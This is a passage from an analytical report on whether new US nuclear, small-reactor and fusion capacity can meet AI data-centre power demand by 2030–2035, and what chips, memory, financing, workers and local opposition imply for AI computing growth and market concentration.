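A second, better-funded plan is the $120 billion agreement that the United States and South Korea outlined in October for six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). Of that, $100 billion is the overnight cost and $20 billion is a reserve for overruns. The eight reactors would supply about 9.4 GW, so the budget is $10,600 per kilowatt, or $12,800 with the reserve. Neither government appears to be counting on the $4,800 per kilowatt estimated for a tenth unit with fast learning. At $10,600 per kilowatt, with a five-year construction period and a 9% return, the electricity would cost about $177 per MWh. Solar with batteries costs less than that in Las Vegas, but it may not be an option in a cloudy northern state.

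The governments haven't named sites or dates for the eight reactors. The reactors at Vogtle each took just over ten years to build, counting from the first concrete. Westinghouse expects that buying parts early will save up to three years, which could cut the time to about seven. A reactor whose construction starts in 2029 could then open in 2036. Finishing the two abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer, as the investment company Brookfield proposes, might be a few years faster.

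Private developers have even bigger plans. Patel (2026), in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, reports that The Nuclear Company has proposed up to six AP1000s in Lewis County, Kentucky, totaling 6.6 GW. A proposal at this stage is weak evidence of what will exist in 2035.

### Small modular reactors

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building the most advanced American project in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its 345 MW reactor, called Natrium, uses liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat away from the fuel. Sodium stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so the reactor can have a thinner vessel. The heat goes into tanks of molten salt, which the plant can draw on to raise its output to 500 MW for several hours when demand peaks.

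TerraPower's Natrium reactor has the first construction permit that the NRC has issued for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, and construction started in April 2026. In September the main contractor, Bechtel, left after the two companies failed to agree on the next phase. TerraPower said the schedule would not change (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that the company still plans to open the plant in 2031. That date is somewhat doubtful because the original target was 2028, TerraPower has no lead contractor for the hardest part of the work, and it still needs an operating licence.

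Kairos Power's reactor design uses coated fuel pebbles cooled by molten salt. The company is building a test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will make heat but no electricity. A second plant there, Hermes 2, is meant to supply up to 50 MW to the grid around Google's data centres from 2030. Google's agreement with Kairos covers 500 MW by 2035. Building test versions first should reveal problems cheaply, but leaves little time to build the other 450 MW.

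X-energy's reactors use helium gas as a coolant and supply 80 MW each. In March 2025 the company and the chemicals maker Dow applied for permission to build four of them at a Dow plant in Texas, to power the plant rather than a data centre. Amazon has invested in X-energy and backs a project of up to 960 MW in Washington State. Amazon and X-energy want 5 GW of capacity by 2039, but most of it would come after the years covered by any current forecast of AI demand.

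Holtec, which owns Palisades, has a more cautious timetable for its own small reactor. The company plans 1.36 GW of capacity at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and is aiming for 2036 (Patel, 2026, *Holtec Targets 2036 for 1.36-GW SMR-300 Project at Oyster Creek*).

| Project | Capacity | Latest step | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades restart | 805 MW | Fuel loaded, November 2026 | End of 2026 |
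| Crane restart | 835 MW | Environmental review finished, September 2026 | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold restart | 615 MW | Federal loan, September 2026 | Early 2029 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 50 MW | Construction permit for an earlier version, 2024 | 2030 |
| TerraPower Natrium | 345 MW | Construction started, April 2026 | 2031 |
| X-energy and Dow, Texas | 320 MW | Applied for a construction permit, 2025 | Early 2030s |
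| US–South Korean plan | About 9.4 GW | Outline agreement, October 2026 | None yet |
| Holtec, Oyster Creek | 1,360 MW | Planned | 2036 |

In 2024 IFP thought that small reactors and geothermal plants could begin to replace on-site gas at AI data centres "within a few years". Two years later, the earliest dates for small reactors are still four or five years away.

### Microreactors and the pilot programme

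Microreactors are smaller still, typically 1 to 20 MW, so a factory could finish one and send it by truck. In 2025 President Trump asked for three new designs to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, under a programme that lets the Department of Energy authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. Four did, from Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Aalo's president said his company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months (Department of Energy, 2026).

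Eight months is very fast for the American nuclear industry. But Aalo's test took place at zero power, meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself without making a useful amount of heat. Physicists first did this in 1942, at half a watt. A power plant has to produce millions of times as much heat, remove it safely for years and turn it into electricity. The companies will generally also need NRC licences to sell that electricity.

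The other difficulty is that a constant gigawatt would take 100 reactors of 10 MW each, all of which would need fuel, security and maintenance. Reactors this small make most sense for military bases and remote mines, where the alternative is diesel brought in by truck. They would be useful for a large AI campus only if factories were making dozens a year.

### Fuel, licences and workers

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and conventional reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%. TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy need between 5% and 20%, a grade known as HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium), which lets a small reactor run longer before refuelling. An enrichment plant makes it by separating natural uranium into a richer part and a leftover part. The amount of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of product is:

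$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_p - x_t}{x_f - x_t}$$

The three *x* terms are the uranium-235 content of the product, of the natural uranium and of the leftovers. If the leftovers contain 0.25% uranium-235, a kilogram of ordinary 5% fuel takes about 10 kg of natural uranium, and a kilogram of HALEU at just under 20% takes 42 kg.

Some advanced reactors, including TerraPower's Natrium, are held back by a shortage of HALEU, a more highly enriched fuel, rather than of uranium itself. Russia was for years the only commercial supplier, and its invasion of Ukraine cut TerraPower off, delaying Natrium by at least two years. The American company Centrus then produced 900 kg in a year at a demonstration plant in Ohio. The Department of Energy had forecast a need for over 40 tonnes by 2030, which would take that plant more than 44 years at the same rate. In January 2026 the department awarded $2.7 billion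 for new enrichment capacity, but such plants take years to build. Restarts, upgrades and AP1000s avoid this problem because they use ordinary fuel.

Licensing is getting faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about two years to approve Natrium's construction permit, and a 2025 executive order requires it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Saving a year matters for a small reactor that takes four years to build, but it makes less difference for large reactors, because several companies already hold licences they haven't used. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists five companies with licences for eight large units. They have built only the two at Vogtle, although the NRC approved one of the others in 2015.

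Finding enough workers may be harder. Vogtle needed about 9,000 at its peak, so five such sites at once would need around 45,000. Many would be electricians, welders and pipefitters, whom data centres and gas plants also need. Small reactors may not need fewer workers per megawatt. *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reports that up to 1,600 construction workers are due to come to Kemmerer, and that Bechtel's departure has left the plans for housing them uncertain. A workforce of 1,600 would be 4.6 workers per megawatt, compared with four at Vogtle. Later units should need fewer if factories take over more of the work.

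A PricewaterhouseCoopers study cited by the industry outlet World Nuclear News projects that building ten AP1000 reactors would take 13 years and support 44,300 jobs a year. If construction began in 2027, the last reactor would open around 2040.

### Fusion

Fusion reactors would join light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be heated to 100 million degrees or more before enough of them fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container could hold. Fusion would make no long-lived spent fuel and couldn't melt down, but no one has yet used it to supply electricity to a grid.

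The usual measure of progress is *Q*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. The National Ignition Facility, a government laboratory in California, passed *Q* = 1 in 2022 by firing lasers at a tiny capsule. In 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, a *Q* of about 4. But the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was less than 3% of the electricity used.

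A power station has to cover those losses. Suppose its heating equipment is 50% efficient and its turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity. For each unit of heating energy that reaches the plasma, the net electricity is:

$$E = 0.4 \times (Q + 1) - 2$$

The station loses energy at *Q* = 1, breaks even at *Q* = 4, and can sell just over half of the electricity it makes at *Q* = 10. These figures leave out the power for magnets, cooling and fuel handling, so a real station would need a somewhat higher *Q*.

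Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a ring-shaped magnetic field to hold its plasma. In 2021 it demonstrated a large superconducting magnet with a field of 20 tesla, about twice as strong as in older designs. The magnet was an advance, but the test did not involve a fusion plasma. Fusion power in a given volume rises with roughly the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field allows a much smaller machine. The company is building a test machine called SPARC, which it planned to start in 2027 and which should exceed *Q* = 1. It has promised a 400 MW plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy half of the output, and the Italian energy company Eni has signed a contract worth over $1 billion.

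Helion, in which Sam Altman is a major investor, made an even bolder promise in 2023, when it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from a plant in Washington State starting in 2028. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, which induces a current in the surrounding coils. Recovering electricity directly would let a plant work at a lower *Q* than one with a steam turbine. Helion's sixth machine passed 100 million degrees in 2021, and in early 2026 the company announced 150 million degrees in its seventh, Polaris. To produce net energy, the plasma also has to be dense enough and hold its heat long enough. At the time of that announcement, Helion had not reported producing more electricity than it used.

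Producing net energy in a single shot leaves several problems to solve before fusion can run a power station. The National Ignition Facility fires about once a day, but a laser power plant would have to fire several times a second. Fast neutrons damage the reactor walls, so owners need wall materials that last for years or robots that can replace the walls quickly. Most designs, including Commonwealth's, also burn tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A plant with 1 GW of fusion heat would use about 56 kg a year, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to breed its own from lithium, which no one has done at the scale of a power plant.

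Helion's approach instead needs helium-3, which is also rare. The company plans to make it in its own machines. Regulation is a smaller obstacle, because the NRC decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors.

Helion could still send a little power to Microsoft in 2028 or soon after, though that would be a surprise, and 50 MW would supply only about 5% of a 1 GW site. A first plant that works in the early 2030s would need years of further work to become reliable and cheap, so it would be unwise to plan on fusion for AI before 2035.

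### How much nuclear power by 2030 and 2035

The estimates below count only capacity added in the United States. The low case assumes delays like those at Vogtle and Natrium, and the high case assumes the leading projects mostly stay on schedule.

| Source | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1.6–2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Upgrades | 0.3–1 GW | 1–2 GW |
| Large new reactors | 0 | 0–4.4 GW |
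| Small reactors and microreactors | 0–0.1 GW | 0.3–3 GW |
| Fusion | 0 | 0–0.4 GW |
| Total | 1.9–3.4 GW | 3.6–12.1 GW |

The restarts are the most certain part of the estimate, and the low figure for 2030 includes all of them except Duane Arnold. The high case for 2035 requires four AP1000s to open within nine years, with construction starting by about 2028. It also requires TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy to each build several plants soon after their first, with little time to learn from it.

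The total for 2030 is 2% to 3% of the 100 GW that American AI could need. It is a larger share of the 30 to 55 GW of additional capacity that the United States could need by then for all purposes, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* (Irish, 2026). Irish runs Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a small reactor, so he has an interest in promoting new designs. But the nuclear investment he recommends regardless of demand is upgrading existing plants.

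The trend that worries Horton would require hundreds of gigawatts by 2035. The nuclear industry will be doing well if it adds 12 GW in the next nine years, and even that would be only a few percent of the power required. Nuclear power could supply a larger share if AI's growth slows, and a reactor that opens in 2036 would still run for 60 years or more. The government wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, which would mean adding about 12 GW every year from now on.

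## What would limit AI once power was plentiful

If electricity no longer limited AI, companies would soon run short of money or chips instead. Plentiful power would probably increase the computing capacity they install in 2027 by between 0 and 25%. The range is wide because power, money and chips are all scarce, and the people who buy and sell them disagree about which is scarcest.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies have enough power for 20 GW of new data centres in a given year, enough money for 22 GW and enough chips for 25 GW. They can build 20 GW. Unlimited power would let them build 22 GW, 10% more, before they ran out of money. If they had unlimited money as well, they could build 25 GW.

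Plentiful power could also let the same budget build more capacity. If each gigawatt costs $60 billion, including $5 billion for an on-site gas plant, doing without the plant would raise what the budget can build from 22 GW to 24 GW. The gain would then be 20%.

### Are chips waiting for power?

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready. In September 2026 Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Goldman Sachs conference that his company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. A month later he said land, power, buildings and construction workers would be the biggest bottleneck of 2027. *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (砺石, 2026) reports that one of his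 interviewers cited an estimate that companies have announced demand for about 50 GW of chips but have sites for only 35 to 40 GW.

Yet chips are scarce too. By July 2026 Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, had sold every processor they could make for the rest of the year (Morgan, 2026, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*). On 1 December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in October that chip supply is harder to expand than power, since builders can get around a slow grid with their own generators, according to a Chinese conference report (李, *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*).

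Huang has made both arguments. At the September conference he also listed shortages of wafers, memory, packaging and connectors, according to 中财网's *高盛科技大会收官* (2026). 董's *高盛TMT大会第三天* reports that he told the conference supply, not demand, limited Nvidia's forecast of 70% revenue growth for the following year. He also gains from the idea that power is scarce because, by his own account, customers who are short of power switch to the chips that do the most work per watt, which he says are Nvidia's.

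Inventories would be the best evidence of whether power or chips are the limit. A power shortage should leave chips piling up in warehouses, while a chip shortage should leave finished buildings with power standing empty. Companies publish little about either, but *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers put Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. So the largest buyers seem to have had powered buildings ready for those chips, unlike Microsoft a year earlier.

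Prices are another clue, because buyers pay the most above cost for whatever is scarcest, but the evidence is mixed. Memory makers reportedly earn gross margins of 88% to 90%, while one buyer paid 46% above the factory price, including all costs, for a place in a turbine maker's order book.

Growth rates are a poorer guide to what limits AI, because they don't show whether an input is in surplus or short. A Stanford course page names energy as the bottleneck because energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%, but chips could still be the scarcer input.

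Nvidia's sales allow a rough check on the estimate of 50 GW of chip demand. Analysts expected revenue of about $400 billion for the financial year that ends in January 2027. Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75%, which would bring the next year's revenue to about $700 billion. In its latest quarter, 93% of its revenue came from data centres. Huang says the company now sells more than $40 billion of products for each gigawatt, though older systems brought in around half that. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, next year's data-centre sales would need 16 to 22 GW. If all other chip designers supplied as much again, which is a guess, the total would be 32 to 43 GW. That is close to the 35 to 40 GW of sites, so neither side of the dispute can be confident about 2027.

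Both sides can also be right about different companies and different months. Chips arrive steadily, whereas a grid connection may bring hundreds of megawatts on a single day. Microsoft had chips before its buildings were ready, while a start-up with a finished building may be waiting for chips it ordered a year ago. Since companies order chips for the sites they expect to have, one late substation can leave a company that was short of chips short of power instead.

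### Wafers, memory and packaging

Making an AI chip takes three main steps. One factory prints the processor's circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Another makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. In the last step, called packaging, a third factory places the processor and memory side by side, so that data can move between them quickly, and mounts them on a base called a substrate.

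TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading processors. In January 2026 it forecast that its AI sales would grow 55% to 60% a year until 2030. By July its head, C. C. Wei, said the growth rate was getting "stronger and stronger", according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). A new factory usually takes two to three years to build and at least another year to reach full output. To get wafers sooner, TSMC is converting older production lines to a newer process. It is also investing another $100 billion in Arizona to build four more factories, which will bring its total investment there to $265 billion.

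Chipmakers hesitate to build for all the demand they hear about, because some of it may not be real. Wei said he believes each customer, but added, "You put all the truths together, it's not the truth." Several companies may be counting on the same business, much as several applications for a grid connection may represent one data centre. The 50 GW of announced chip demand could be inflated for the same reason. Long contracts reduce the risk for suppliers. Nvidia has supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, and its commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

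Memory may be even harder to expand. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, said at the October conference that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary server memory. So a factory that switches to HBM makes much less memory in total. Supply has grown quickly so far. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, meaning how much data they can read from memory per second, was growing 4.1-fold a year. But much of that growth came from faster memory rather than more factories, and three companies make almost all HBM.

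Memory makers and TSMC both need more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Rasgon estimates that the industry could raise its 2026 spending on chipmaking machines from an expected $120 billion to about $155 billion by using existing factories more fully. He considers forecasts above $200 billion too optimistic because there is nowhere to put the machines. New cleanrooms start to open in 2027, with more in 2028 and 2029. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, also calls cleanrooms a key constraint and says it is nearly sold out.

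The best-known shortage of the early AI boom was in chip packaging capacity, which TSMC expanded quickly. By most estimates, it could package about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, roughly twice as many as a year earlier. Packaging lines take less time to add than wafer factories because they are simpler.

The substrate is now a bigger problem, and Patel considers it one of the most critical shortages in the supply chain. The Japanese companies that supply it have been cautious about expanding. It is also getting harder to make, because chip designers are putting more chips in each package. Huang said such large packages tend to warp, which causes defects.

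### Money

Patel puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at more than $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 43 GW of AI capacity in 2027, more than all that exists today. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $2.6 trillion. Epoch AI finds that companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so spending would have to more than double even if power stayed scarce. At Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the total would still be $1.9 trillion.

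Whether investors will provide that much is disputed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion in loans connected with the plan. Investors arranged much of this lending early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

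About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys the machines as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the machines sold, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss, up to $29 billion. Broadcom helps make the chips, so it profits when Anthropic uses more of them.

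The interest rates show how much lenders value that promise. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the debt, the $24 billion that Broadcom supports, and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because the supported lenders also get repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The developers raised this money before the buildings existed, which suggests lenders will pay for construction if they trust the future tenant.

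Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. That seems right for a developer with Anthropic's growth and suppliers, but it is less convincing for the whole industry, because 87% of the money for the chips depended on Broadcom's support. Broadcom and its partners want to use similar arrangements for more than 20 GW by 2028, which would take about $690 billion of loans at the same cost per gigawatt. Broadcom could owe up to $580 billion if it supported those loans in the same proportion and its customers failed together.

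Borrowing was also expensive by October. According to 李, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, and the cloud company CoreWeave would have had to pay nearly 15% on unsecured debt. Patel said companies other than hyperscalers account for nearly half of the demand for new data centres. Most of them can't get loans unless a hyperscaler promises to rent the capacity. The Information called capital rather than computing the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three such companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda.

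Interest rates matter more to these companies than the price of electricity does. In Epoch AI's cost estimate, the IT hardware for a gigawatt of server power costs $30 billion. If investors want a return of 15% instead of 9%, the yearly cost of that hardware rises by about $1.2 billion, which is twice the yearly electricity bill.

Even the largest companies have started to borrow heavily. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that trouble will spread. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying its loans, Broadcom might have to cover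 billions of dollars of losses just as it lost a major customer.

Nvidia faces similar criticism over a plan, announced in August, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Critics say Nvidia helps to fund its own customers, as the equipment maker Lucent did before the dot-com crash. Huang replies that Nvidia invests little compared with what it earns and checks that a company has real contracts before investing.

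Those contracts depend on people continuing to pay for AI. So far, demand seems to be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the amount of text AI models process was growing about tenfold a year, while computing capacity grew 3.4-fold. Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Money is the quickest of these inputs to expand, since a large loan takes months rather than years to arrange. It is also the quickest to lose, because lenders could withdraw within weeks if demand slowed.

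### Builders and neighbours

A data centre with plentiful power still needs people to build it. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by about 9% in the decade to 2034. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so data centre builders who need more electricians sooner must outbid other employers, which they can afford to do. New power plants and lines need electricians too, so the shortage could get worse before power becomes plentiful.

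Builders also need permission from local governments, and voters increasingly oppose giving it. On 3 November 2026, they rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across the United States, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). These places were probably not typical, since a project is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But a national survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

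Some local governments have temporarily stopped considering data centre projects. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on them. Lawsuits can cause longer delays. In the same month a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given residents proper notice. A developer can often move to a friendlier county, so local opposition slows construction more than it reduces the total built. But moving means finding new land and applying for another grid connection.

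Plentiful power would remove one reason for this opposition. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Across the four grids they studied, data centres paid only $3.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth. More supply would lower prices, and AI companies could afford to pay the other $5.1 billion. Some people would still object to the noise, the water use or the buildings themselves.

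Because of obstacles like these, companies will probably build less than planned. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance broker Marsh, expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss their developers' timelines.

### How much faster AI computing could grow

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing 3.4-fold a year, which means that each year's additions are 2.4 times what existed at the start. If plentiful power raised the additions by a fraction *x*, the total would grow by a factor of:

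$$g = 1 + 2.4 \times (1 + x)$$

The value of *x* for 2027 depends on how many chips arrive and how many sites would have had power anyway. The table assumes that growth would otherwise continue at 3.4-fold, that buildings and workers are available wherever there is power, and that investors pay for everything.

| Case for 2027 | Extra capacity installed | Growth in total AI computing |
|---|---|---|
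| Chips or money are already the limit | 0 | 3.4-fold |
| Sites for 35 GW, chips for 43 GW | 23% | 3.9-fold |
| Sites for 35 GW, chips for 50 GW | 43% | 4.4-fold |

The last case is unlikely, because it requires chipmakers to meet all the announced demand, and Huang says customers are receiving far fewer chips than they need. Even the middle case would cost nearly $500 billion more than building 35 GW, in a year when AI spending already has to double. The gain is therefore probably in the lower half of the 0–23% range. In the middle case, the industry would reach any given level of computing only about six weeks sooner.

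Plentiful power would also let operators keep old chips running instead of replacing them to free up electricity, but this would add very little computing capacity. When total capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide less than 3% of it.

The gain could be larger in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 40 GW that year, slightly less than in 2027. If chip supply grew by 55% from 43 GW, in line with TSMC's forecast for its AI sales, there would be enough chips for about 67 GW. With unlimited power, companies could then install two-thirds more than SemiAnalysis expects, but that would cost $4 trillion. Huang expects the world to spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure only by 2030. If investors provided $3 trillion in 2028, companies could build 50 GW, 25% more than SemiAnalysis expects.

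After that, growth would depend mainly on chip factories. If AI chip sales grow by 55% to 60% a year and performance per dollar keeps improving by 37% a year, the computing capacity sold will slightly more than double each year, compared with 3.4-fold growth today. Even with unlimited power, AI computing would therefore grow more slowly than it does now unless chipmakers expand faster than TSMC forecast in January.

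## Whether plentiful power would let more companies compete

Plentiful power would help a small AI company catch up only if power is its main constraint. Most small companies need money and chips more than they need power, while some of their largest rivals have been short of power. Ending the power shortage would therefore do little to spread AI computing among more companies, and it could give the largest ones a bigger share.

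### Who has the computing power now

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimates include delivered chips that are not yet running, and they count rented chips toward the share of the cloud company that owns them.

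The developers of leading models use much less than the hyperscalers own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share chips with their parent companies' other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Likely range | Share of world total |
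|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares assume that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the time, an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On that assumption, the five developers used 38% of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, freely available models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and other uses.

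That leaves the leaders plenty of room to take a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. If two developers start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia provides about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90%, but that figure probably leaves out most chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nearly all these designers depend on TSMC, which took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to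 Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). DRAMeXchange puts TSMC's revenue for the quarter at $40.2 billion and that of Samsung, its nearest rival, at $3.3 billion.

Cloud services are a little less concentrated than they were a year ago. Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share fell from 63% to 61% in a year, after two years of small increases recorded in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The figures cover all cloud services, not just AI.

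Model development has been the easiest part of the AI industry to enter. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of competition in AI, Korinek and Vipra (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced something better than the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. OpenAI kept its lead in customers longer than its technical lead.

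### How scarce power protects large companies

Perault (2025) argues in *Speed-to-Power* that energy could become a lasting barrier to competition. The publisher, a16z, is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would gain from policies that favour them. Perault writes that hyperscalers can sign long contracts at good prices, while start-ups face higher rates and long waits. One hyperscale project can also take all the capacity a utility plans to add in a region for years, leaving none for a smaller data centre nearby.

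Suppose a start-up wants a constant 100 MW for ten years at $150 per MWh, about the price Meta reportedly pays in Ohio. It would have to commit to paying $131 million a year, or $1.3 billion in all. Meta can easily make that commitment, but a start-up that may not exist in three years can't. A power company that builds a plant for the start-up could be left without a customer.

Perault gives no figure for the hyperscalers' share of power contracts, but their nuclear deals are large. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to buy or help pay for nearly 8 GW from American reactors that are running, reopening or due for upgrades. By comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. But nuclear plants are an extreme case, because few other companies could sign a 20-year contract for a whole plant. Small companies can buy other kinds of power.

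Some reforms to grid connections, such as bigger deposits and auctions for places in the queue, could add to the large companies' advantage.

Still, scarce power protects the companies that already have it, and these aren't always hyperscalers. Neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, have sometimes had power when Microsoft didn't. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents computing capacity from neoclouds and provides it to its own customers. The quarterly revenue of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Part of that growth probably came from customers the hyperscalers didn't have the capacity to serve. If Microsoft could get power anywhere within months, it would need CoreWeave less.

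Most AI start-ups rent chips by the hour rather than buying electricity themselves, so a power shortage raises the rent they pay. By May 2026 the hourly price had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. More data centres would lower the price, and this may be the main way plentiful power could help small developers.

Companies that rent computing power can also be served after the provider's own products. In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company was so short of computing power that it served Copilot, its own AI assistant, before the customers of its cloud business, Azure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Plentiful electricity would end this only if a lack of electricity caused the shortage. If Microsoft then ran short of chips, it would have the same reason to put Copilot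 first.

### An example with two companies

Suppose a leader and an entrant each install as much computing capacity as the scarcer of their two inputs, power and chips, allows. If the entrant installs *E* gigawatts and the leader *L*, the entrant's share of their total is:

$$s = \frac{E}{E + L}$$

The table shows what happens to two such pairs of companies when power becomes unlimited. The companies and numbers are invented.

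| What each company has | Installed before | Installed after | Entrant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: power for 2 GW, chips for 3 GW. Entrant: 0.1 GW of each | 2 GW and 0.1 GW | 3 GW and 0.1 GW | Falls from 4.8% to 3.2% |
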